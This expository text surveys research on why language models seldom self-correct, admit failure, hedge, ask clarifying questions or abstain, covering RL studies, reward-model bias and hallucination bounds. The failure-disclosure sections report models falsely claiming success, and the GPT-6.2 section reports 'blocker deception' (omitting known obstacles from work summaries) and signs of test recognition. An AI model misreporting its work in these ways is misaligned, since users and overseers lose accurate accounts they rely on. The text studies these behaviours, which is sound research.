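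### Early attempts to train self-correction

Before reasoning models became common, researchers found that SFT on examples of correction taught surprisingly little. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition math problems, then told it there might be an error and asked it to rewrite its solution if so. Without extra training, rewriting made the answers worse, because the model spoiled far more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones.

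| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

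(The last two columns are shares of all problems.) The best SFT model gained 1.8 percentage points between attempts, and most of its improvement over the untrained model came from leaving correct answers alone. When pairs of right answers were added to the training data, the model stopped correcting anything. Kumar and colleagues call this *behavior collapse*. A model can do well on its training data by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

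They also found a *distribution shift*, meaning that the errors in the training data differed from those the model made after training. As SFT continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old attempts but worse at correcting its new ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the model's current attempts, which removed the shift, but behavior collapse remained. The reward was the same whether the model corrected an error or answered correctly the first time, so it added no particular incentive to learn correction. This is a milder form of the third explanation, in which the reward fails to encourage the behavior rather than punishing it.

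Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, first trains the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for improving between them. If the bonus is twice the change in score, the second attempt earns 3 points for fixing a wrong answer (1 for being right and a bonus of 2), 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The gain in accuracy between attempts rose to 4.4 percentage points. Much of the benefit again came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the share of wrong first answers that the model fixed also rose, from about 10% to 14.5%.

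*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) later supported the concern about distribution shift. The researchers inserted artificial errors into reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. The training didn't significantly improve performance even on simple tasks, and models that caught one of their own errors often repeated it.

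These results seem to conflict with the successful fine-tuning by Tsui and by Yang and Jia, but the tests were different. Tsui measured the 76.0% reduction on planted errors. Yang and Jia used a model's own wrong answers, but apparently ones it had given before fine-tuning, much like the old attempts that Kumar's model also learned to correct. Neither result shows that a model will catch the mistakes it makes after fine-tuning.

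## Admitting failure after reinforcement learning

A model that can't fix a mistake can still tell its user that the attempt failed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether a small model fine-tuned to do this would keep doing it after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times, starting from the same model. It ended up about equally good at the task each time, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from about a quarter to nine-tenths.

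They call the behavior *failure disclosure*, which means saying that one's attempt at a task has failed. Unlike self-correction, it doesn't require a better answer. A model that discloses its failures can be wrong just as often, but its users know which answers to distrust.

### Teaching the habit and then ignoring it

The main task was a version of Countdown in which the player must use each of four numbers exactly once to reach a target. In an invented example, the player has 4, 6, 7 and 9 and must make 57. A model writes 9 × 6 − 7 + 4, which is 51. It discloses the failure only if it adds that the result misses the target and so the attempt failed, not if it stops without comment or states that the expression equals 57.

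The researchers started from a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with SFT to report its failures, then ran 300 steps of GRPO with a reward for solving the problem. A failed attempt received the same reward whether or not the model admitted the failure. As in several recent recipes for training reasoning models, there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective encouraged the model to keep admitting failure.

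Disclosure was measured on a set of problems the model often fails, counting only answers it finished. Before reinforcement learning, the model disclosed 67.7% of its failures. Afterwards, the average over the 20 runs was 62.8%, with ten runs above the starting rate and ten below. Individual runs ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the solve rate stayed between 34.0% and 49.0%. The standard deviation across runs was 3.9 times as large for disclosure as for the solve rate.

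Reinforcement learning therefore made the habit unreliable rather than uniformly weaker. A developer who trained the model once could have concluded that the procedure preserves honest reporting or that it eliminates honest reporting, depending on the run. The pattern also appeared in a second set of 20 runs that began from a different fine-tuned model, and on a broader set of problems that the researchers hadn't selected for difficulty.

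The runs shared their pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and reward, so these can't explain why one run disclosed three times as many failures as another. The scarcity of such disclosures in pretraining text could explain why a model needs SFT to learn the habit, but this experiment doesn't test that. It does show that the next stage of training may undo an improvement made by SFT.

In some of the undisclosed failures, the model falsely claimed success. These cases made up between 9% and 28% of all finished failures, depending on the run. In the other undisclosed failures, the model stopped without claiming success or admitting failure.

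### Other models and tasks

| Model on Countdown | Runs | Failures disclosed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |

Disclosure varied most relative to solve rate in OLMo, where it varied about 7.5 times as much. Qwen2.5-1.5B also did a second task, finding the shortest path between two points. Across 20 runs of that task, its disclosure rate covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%, while its solve rate stayed between 46% and 61%.

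The results for larger models are less clear. In 19 runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, disclosure varied widely, with false claims of success making up 2% to 59% of finished failures. The instability therefore persists at this size, but it is less specific to disclosure, because the solve rate also varied more than in the small model.

The prompt asked the 32-billion-parameter model to report failures, a habit it had not been taught through SFT. This setup tests whether the instability depends on a newly taught habit. Disclosure still varied widely across eight runs, but so did the solve rate. The automatic detector also missed many admissions. After the researchers calibrated it against answers they had read without knowing which run each came from, disclosure ranged from 17.3% to 100%.

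Eight runs with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, also differed in disclosure, but by less than the GRPO runs. In smaller experiments with models from the Gemma and Phi families, Feng and colleagues found no spread as large. Something about how developers made those models, possibly their pretraining text, may preserve disclosure.

### How runs with the same recipe diverge

Ordinary repeat runs use different random seeds, which change both the order of the problems and the model's random choices. The researchers found that much smaller differences were enough. In one test, they kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of data into smaller pieces. The division makes no mathematical difference, but computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. If a computer rounded every sum to a whole number, (10 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to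 10, while 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 11.

Six ways of running the same training produced disclosure rates from 18.6% to 84.8%, with solve rates between 32.7% and 46.3%. Repeating a run without changing anything gave exactly the same result in five out of five cases. Tiny rounding differences can grow this much because the model learns from its own attempts. If a rounding difference changes one word in an attempt, the model may earn a different reward, which slightly changes the weights it uses for later attempts.

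Runs can also diverge late in training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the randomness in the model's future attempts. By step 300, the share of failures the model disclosed ranged from 11.2% to 88.0% across the ten continuations. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the median standard deviation was 10 percentage points.

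To disclose a failure, the model has to check its answer, reach a place in the text where a report could go, begin the report and finish it, and it can fail at any of these steps. On Countdown, the models nearly always reached such a place (median probability 95.2%) but differed widely in how often they then admitted failure. SFT had taught them to leave a blank line before a report. Inserting that line for them made admissions more frequent and the runs more alike. Adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong didn't make the runs any more consistent. Supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect than the blank line.

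At this step, the models depended more on a cue for starting a report than on evidence that they had failed. The test can't show whether a silent model had recognized its error. The weak step also differs between tasks. On a grid puzzle, the models rarely checked their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to the training mix.

Although the reward does not depend on admissions, it could still discourage them indirectly. An admission occurs only in a failed attempt, and when another attempt in the group succeeds, GRPO makes every token of the failed one less likely, including the admission. Feng and colleagues found that this side effect discouraged admissions in all 517 groups where it could arise. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, protecting admissions from this effect raised their rate by an average of 19 percentage points.

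That gain could have occurred even if the side effect had not been reducing disclosure. A failure that ends in silence has the same negative advantage, so the two effects may roughly cancel, and shielding only the admissions would then make them more likely. The nearly unchanged average over the 20 original runs is consistent with this. Follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs didn't show that shielding reliably makes runs more alike. Removing the negative signal from all failures didn't eliminate the spread between runs, and it lowered task performance. So the third rival explanation, a reward that discourages the behavior, accounts for little of what happened here.

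### A phrase with and without a cue

The instability might have been specific to admitting failure, perhaps because models resist it. To check this, the researchers taught the model to write a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." In one version of the training data, the phrase appeared in some examples, but nothing in the prompt determined which. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs.

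In another version, every prompt ended with either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the model learned to begin with the phrase after A and leave it out after B. All 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 of them still did at step 300. The reward ignored the phrase in both versions, so a behavior can survive training that never rewards it if the model has learned exactly when to produce it.

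A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that the model uses the phrase with probability *p*, and that the phrase has no effect on the reward. Some attempts that contain it will still succeed by luck, which pushes *p* up, and others will fail, which pushes it down. If the phrase is a single yes-or-no choice, the typical size of these random changes in *p* is proportional to

(*p* × (1 − *p*))^1.5

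This is 0.125 at *p* = 50% and about 0.001 at 99%, less than a hundredth as much. Without a marker, the model can only learn how often the phrase appears overall, so *p* stays somewhere in the middle, where chance changes it most. With the marker, *p* is close to 100% after A and close to 0% after B, so chance hardly changes it.

The formula also gives about 0.001 at *p* = 1%. A behavior that starts out rare should therefore mostly stay rare when the reward doesn't depend on it, and its final rate should be similar across runs. Rarity would make a behavior weak in every run, whereas a missing cue would make it strong in some runs and weak in others. Failure disclosure, which started at 67.7%, looks like the second case. In the key-and-hammer game, runs also ended with very different results, but there the switch earned more reward and the difficulty was finding it often enough.

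A pretraining corpus could contain many admissions of failure and still teach an unstable habit of making them if the preceding text gives no sign of when one is called for. A direct test would separately vary how many admissions the corpus contains and how clearly the preceding text signals them, then repeat the reinforcement learning many times for each combination.

The lack of a marker in the prompt can't be the only reason that admissions varied so much. The researchers also taught the model another control phrase, "A copper kettle rests on the kitchen shelf", to write when it failed a problem. This phrase had the same trigger as an admission, with no marker in the prompt, yet its frequency was relatively stable across runs. However, a phrase that survives training may not keep its meaning. In one test, such a codeword survived, but this didn't ensure that the model still used it when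 it failed.

### Anchoring the model to its starting point

Feng and colleagues found a way to make disclosure more consistent without rewarding it. Their method, *reference anchoring*, adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which already reports failures. They apply the penalty only to failed attempts in the correct format, so the model remains free to change on the problems it solves. The training objective becomes

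reward − 0.04 × (distance from the starting model, on failed attempts)

where distance means how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from the starting model's.

| Setting | Standard deviation of disclosure across runs | Effect on solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 18.9 → 8.9 points | About 6 points lower |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | Falls by about 70% | About 8 points lower |
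| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 28.1 → 9.0 points | 6.9 points higher |

Part of the improvement in the first row arises because the anchored models learn more slowly and so have less chance to drift. To control for this, the researchers compared the anchored runs with the unanchored runs at an earlier step, where they solved the same share of problems. The unanchored standard deviation at that step was 13.9 points, so anchoring still reduced it by 36%.

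Anchoring stabilizes the model's starting habit but doesn't necessarily strengthen it. In the small model on Countdown, the average disclosure rate stayed about the same. In the 7-billion-parameter model it rose substantially, because false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of finished failures and silent endings fell from 21% to 2%. The gain in solve rate at that size comes from 19 pairs of runs on a single task, so it is weak evidence that larger models can be anchored without lowering their solve rate.

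The drop in the small models' solve rate may be hard to avoid. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the end of the answer, where the report goes, they couldn't detect any benefit. When they applied it only to the failed reasoning before the report, the spread roughly halved, but the solve rate fell by about as much as under the full penalty. The model has to change its reasoning to solve more problems, so the penalty that preserves the reports also slows its learning.

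The timing of the penalty also matters. When training continued from ten saved states that the model had reached with anchoring, keeping the penalty on reduced the later spread by more than half compared with switching it off. Introducing the penalty only at step 150, after ordinary training, gave a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance.

### Rewarding admissions directly

A more obvious remedy is to reward the model for admitting failure. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 by training a version of GPT-5 to write what they call *confessions*. After the model answers, they ask it for a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this account depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by confessing to a bad answer.

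This removes the indifference that let disclosure drift in the Countdown runs, and the request signals exactly when a report is due, much as the marker did for the harmless phrase. However, a model that can confess when asked may still leave the failure out of its answer, which is often all the user reads. The method also needs a grader that can tell an honest account from a dishonest one. That is easy for Countdown, where a program can check the arithmetic, and harder for a long research task.

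In experiments on programming problems, Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding reports could increase them or bring them back after a decline, but could not restore them once they had disappeared from the model's attempts. They consider anchoring more useful for the many good habits that developers haven't listed in advance or can't easily score.

### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

Deployed models make similar omissions when they summarize their work on long tasks. A model may find that a file it needs is missing, work around the problem and never mention it. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and measured it in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it released in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's account of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were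 more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the omissions became more common in two tests, but adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced them. Since instructions elicited many of the missing reports, the models were evidently able to make them but not disposed to do so unprompted.

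The cause is harder to identify. A reward for completed work could have made the models less likely to mention obstacles. The difference between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 could also be partly chance, if reports of obstacles vary between training runs as much as admissions did in the small models. Retraining GPT-6.2 several times would show whether they do, but it would be extremely expensive for a model of that size.

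Instructions may also be an unreliable fix. The prompt asked the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to report failures in each of its eight runs, but its disclosure rate still varied widely from run to run. Codex's instructions worked for the versions of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI tested, but further reinforcement learning could change how well the models follow them. Tests may also become less informative, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested.

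## Hedging and asking for clarification

A model can also warn its user before anything has visibly gone wrong, either by hedging with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" or by asking what the user meant. Chatbots have tended to do little of either. Scarcity in pretraining text is a poor explanation for the lack of hedging, because people hedge a lot in writing and models come to favor confident phrasing only after training on human preferences. That training also makes models worse at judging when to ask a question, but it explains less of the shortage of clarifying questions than of the shortage of hedges.

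### Hedges in ordinary text

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, first studied how a hedge in the prompt affects a model's answer. They placed 50 markers of certainty or uncertainty after trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and had GPT-3, a base model, complete the sentence. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 averaged 47% accuracy after markers of uncertainty and 40% after markers of certainty.

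Accuracy was lowest after phrases with verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named the right capital for only 14% of countries, although many other phrases gave perfect accuracy on the same questions. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap between hedges and expressions of confidence, with accuracies of 82.2% and 79.3%. The familiarity of the phrases doesn't explain these results, since the correlation between accuracy and how unlikely the phrase was under the model was only −0.03.

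Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public pretraining corpus. They counted four phrases in its text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

| Phrases | Per million words of questions | Per million words of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

In answers, the uncertain phrases outnumber the certain ones by about four to one, so GPT-3 may have learned that "I'm sure" tends to come from someone who needs help. The count also weakens the simple claim that models rarely hedge because hedges are rare in their corpus. These hedges are most common in answers, and a chatbot is nearly always answering, so their frequency in answers matters more than their frequency in the whole corpus.

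Four phrases on one group of websites can't show how often writers hedge *when they are unsure*, which is the conditional frequency a model would need to learn. Many hedges also have little to do with doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that people often used "I think" to soften an instruction, as in "I think this should work for you". Confident words can also mislead. Of 100 uses of "100%" that they read, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. A model could learn from such text to hedge often without learning to hedge when it is unsure.

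Academic prose contains hedges too, although the measured rate depends on which words are counted. *SciZoom* (2026) searched for ten hedges, including "may" and "likely", in machine-learning papers and found 1.88 per 1,000 words before chatbots came into use. The true rate must be higher, because the list leaves out common hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably".

Which part of a paper enters the corpus also matters. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of claims in eight journals. In most fields, nearly every article contained hedges, but in six journals the main result sounded more certain in the abstract than in the discussion section. A corpus with many abstracts and few full papers would therefore give a model a more confident version of the same research.

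Chatbots may be making hedges rarer in text that later models will learn from. In *SciZoom*, hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after chatbots arrived, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed about as common. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that qualifying words in 1.8 million engineering articles fell 13.0% below their projected level and that emphatic words rose 20.1%. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found less hedging in AI, statistics and quantitative biology preprints but more in medical ones. Chatbots can't be the only cause of the decline, because hedging in the journal *Science* was already falling between 1997 and 2021, according to a study that Thelwall cites.

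### Confident answers that are wrong

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the hedges that models write themselves. The researchers gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or uncertainty. Prompts that asked for such markers raised the share to 65%, so the models could express how certain they were but weren't disposed to do so unprompted.

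Even when asked, the models expressed confidence more often than doubt, with a confident phrase in 20% of answers across the various prompts and a hedge in 14%. The wording gave some indication of accuracy, since 68% of the hedged answers were wrong, but so were 47% of the confident ones.

Two models can hedge equally often but differ in how informative their hedges are, so making a model hedge more doesn't necessarily make it more informative. Suppose that each model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and hedges 30. If the first hedges exactly the 30 wrong answers, users can identify every wrong answer from its hedges. If the second picks 30 answers to hedge at random, about 21 of them will be right, the same 70% as among its other answers, so its hedges don't help users judge which answers are right.

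Leaving out hedges also causes a problem, because it makes a model sound sure of everything. In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues showed the start of a chatbot's answer and asked whether participants would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants chose to rely on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that claimed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

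To find where the confidence came from, the researchers compared three versions of GPT-3. When asked to use epistemic markers, the base model and the version after SFT both used more hedges than confident phrases. The version that had also been trained on human preferences used more confident phrases than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, although that comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimization.

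Neither the base models nor the middle version of GPT-3, which had been through SFT, preferred confident phrases, which suggests that the preference did not come from pretraining text or SFT examples. Because the prompts asked for markers, the comparison shows which kind each version preferred, but not how often it would have hedged unprompted.

### Raters and reward models

Preference optimization often relies on a *reward model*, which learns from raters' choices to score new responses. Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model to score different openings to an answer about a capital city. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, compared with 0.82 for confident phrases and −1.86 for hedges.

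They then examined the preference data behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. The bias is small. If the data contained equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, raters chose a response with a hedge about 47% of the time. Some of that might not be bias, because a writer who hedges is more likely to be wrong, and raters may have been rejecting the errors.

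Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed that ambiguity by keeping the answer fixed. They gave five reward models pairs such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged one. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Four of the five were among the best available reward models, so the problem had persisted in newer models than the one Zhou and colleagues tested.

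Fein and colleagues found that they could remove much of this bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction **p**, scaled to length 1. Then they removed that direction from each activation **h** before the model computed its score:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

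After this change, the reward models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. This shows that the models had some information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedging had obscured.

A biased reward model doesn't always make the chatbot trained on it more confident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used one of the same five reward models to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. Its expressed confidence stayed at the starting level. It rose only when they added a penalty for long responses:

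reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With the length penalty λ at 4 or 8, the model wrote shorter and more confident responses and became less accurate on open-ended trivia. Hedges make responses longer, so the penalty favors dropping them. At λ = 4, a 12-token hedge lowers the score by about half a point. However, the model had already been post-trained, so preference optimization could have removed many of its hedges before the experiment.

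Raters' dislike of hedges isn't inevitable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instructs an AI rater to score honesty separately and to give high marks to responses that are either correct and confident or precise about what they are unsure of. Whether this works depends on how well the rater can tell which answers are correct, because the same hedge can deserve credit in one response but not in another.

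Outcome-reward reinforcement learning scores answers regardless of their wording, much as benchmarks do when they give full credit for a lucky guess. Its effects on hedging are less consistent. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GRPO, the method used in the key-and-hammer game, markedly reduced self-correction phrases such as "wait" on competition math problems. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that the number of uncertain expressions varied much more after such training. Both results concern the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so they may be weak evidence about hedging in the answer itself.

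### Whether hedges match a model's confidence

A model might use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If "perhaps" always meant 90% confidence in one model's answers, a user could learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

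In one study, researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new responses contradicted the sentence. If 2 of 10 did, the confidence was 80%. They defined the meaning of a hedge, for a given model and set of questions, as the average confidence of the sentences that contained it. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 90%, 70% and 50%, it meant 70%.

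Liu and Cohan used each model's average confidence for a given hedge to predict its confidence in new sentences. Within one set of questions, these averages were fairly informative, with an average error between 8 and 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When they used averages from one set to predict confidence on another, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. A hedge that indicated 70% confidence on trivia could indicate a quite different level on science questions, which makes it hard for users to learn how to interpret it.

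In most models, the hedges also differed little in average confidence, even though confidence in individual sentences ranged from 0 to 100%. When Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, ranking the phrases by confidence gave similar orders across tasks, with correlations of 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models. Excluding unhedged sentences lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is much more informative than which hedge it contains.

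Larger models generally used each hedge more consistently but were no better at giving different hedges different meanings. The prompt told the models to hedge when uncertain, so the results don't show how often they would do so unprompted. The method also counts a model as fully confident if it repeats the same false answer every time, so a hedge could match the model's confidence perfectly and still fail to warn the user. Liu and Cohan tested only post-trained models, which leaves open whether base models use hedges any more accurately.

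### Clarifying questions and acknowledgments

When a model is unsure what the user wants, a question is more useful than a hedge. Linguists call what speakers do to make sure they understand each other *grounding*. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counted three kinds of it. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant ("Oh, like a head girl?"), a follow-up question asks for more information, and an acknowledgment signals understanding ("I see").

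They took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the human's message and the model's. Overall, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one of the three acts. Differences in topic can't explain this gap, because the human and model messages followed the same conversations.

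The table shows how often messages in the emotional-support conversations contained each act.

| Who wrote the message | Follow-up question | Acknowledgment | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporter | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to use all three | 42.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and preference optimization | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

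Frequency isn't enough here either, because a chatbot that asks a question at every turn would be exhausting. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured whether the model used an act at the same points as the human, with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a human asks a follow-up question in 28% of turns and a model does so in 11%, they will agree in about 67% of turns by chance, mostly because neither asks. If they agree in 71% of turns, κ is (0.71 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.12, which is close to the measured figure for GPT-3.5. Between humans, κ was 0.30 to 0.48.

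Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions made it ask follow-ups about one and a half times as often as the human supporters, but its agreement with them on when to ask (κ) rose only to 0.26. For clarifying questions, κ fell slightly below zero, meaning the timing was slightly worse than chance. As with hedges, a prompt could change how often the model asked questions more easily than whether it asked them at the right time.

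### Separating fine-tuning from preference optimization

To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SFT and then preference optimization, saving ten checkpoints in each stage. Agreement with humans (κ) showed no trend during SFT but fell steadily for all three acts during preference optimization, with correlations between training steps and κ of −0.70 to −0.89. In Llama models trained on human preference data, κ also fell, by about 40% on average, and the models used the acts 7% to 12% less often.

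The preference data gives a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the set used for Mistral, 13.77% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected responses. Raters who see only one exchange have little reason to value a question over immediate help, because the benefit of asking comes in the next exchange.

But preference optimization can't account for the whole gap. Before it began, Mistral was already asking clarifying questions in only 0.5% of messages, compared with 3.1% for humans. That rate didn't fall further, and acknowledgments became more common, but preference optimization clearly damaged the timing. The shortage of clarifying questions must have come from pretraining or SFT, and the experiment can't show which, since the researchers didn't report results for Mistral's base model. The SFT data is a plausible source, because the assistant asked a question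 of any kind in only 11.83% of its conversations.

### Questions in real chat logs

These results came from crowd workers' conversations and models playing a role. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* with logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models, from the public WildChat collection and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and the users in 6% of theirs. Users also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots.

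The chatbots' 2% rate is weaker evidence that they asked too little than it seems, because in a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in 2% of turns. However, those tasks were narrower and may have needed fewer questions. Better evidence is that users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots but only 3% with human assistants. Instead of asking, the chatbots often covered several possibilities at once, giving more than the user had requested in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

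In the later experiment, the chatbots used too many acknowledgments, the opposite of the 2023 result, probably because the two experiments defined acknowledgments differently. The 2023 experiment counted a message only if it did nothing except acknowledge, whereas the later one also counted phrases such as "I can help you" at the start of a longer answer. Chatbots often express understanding, but they rarely stop there and let the user continue.

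Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening requests. Some, such as "I need to remove a heart" or a piece of code with no instructions, can't be answered usefully until the model asks a question. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They answered directly in 96% of cases where no question was needed, but asked an appropriate question in only 2.2% of the others. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4o.

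Some of the test's labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, though many users would be content with a general answer.

Prompting a model to ask questions only when the request seemed to need it helped much more than the general instruction had helped GPT-3.5. The researchers trained a small model to forecast, from the request alone, whether the user would later have to clarify or follow up. When it predicted that the user would, they prompted Llama-3.1-8B to ask a question, which raised its score to 54%. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because RIFTS contains only requests whose outcomes such forecasters had predicted correctly, and on unselected conversations the forecaster was only modestly better than chance.

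Shaikh and colleagues suspect that pretraining also contributes to the problem. They point to evidence that base models already tend to carry out instructions, perhaps because the web contains so many articles that provide what their titles describe. An article can't ask its reader a question and wait for the reply, so the training data of a model that learned mainly from articles would contain far more requests answered immediately than requests answered with a question.

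## Saying "I don't know"

People who don't know the answer to a question usually leave it for someone else, so written answers seldom say "I don't know". That could make models weak at abstention, which means withholding a definite answer when no reliable one is available. The strongest rival explanation is that models guess because guessing gets a better score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which they revised for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They also argue that scarcity matters, but they mean the scarcity of facts that appear only once in the corpus, rather than of admissions of ignorance.

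### Errors from error-free text

Suppose that a corpus contains no false statements at all. A model that learns to predict it will still produce some, because generating true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements come from the corpus and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that

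error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. If the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It can therefore do no better than chance on the test, and a misclassification rate of one half implies that nearly all the dates it generates are wrong.

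The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur in the corpus. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its δ would be large and it would predict text poorly. So false statements are unavoidable only for a model that imitates its corpus well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to the rest, and never be wrong.

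The number of facts a model has to guess depends on how many of them occur only once. Alan Turing devised the estimate behind this step: the share of observations seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be ones the model has never seen. For arbitrary facts such as these, with no pattern to learn, the bound becomes

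error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

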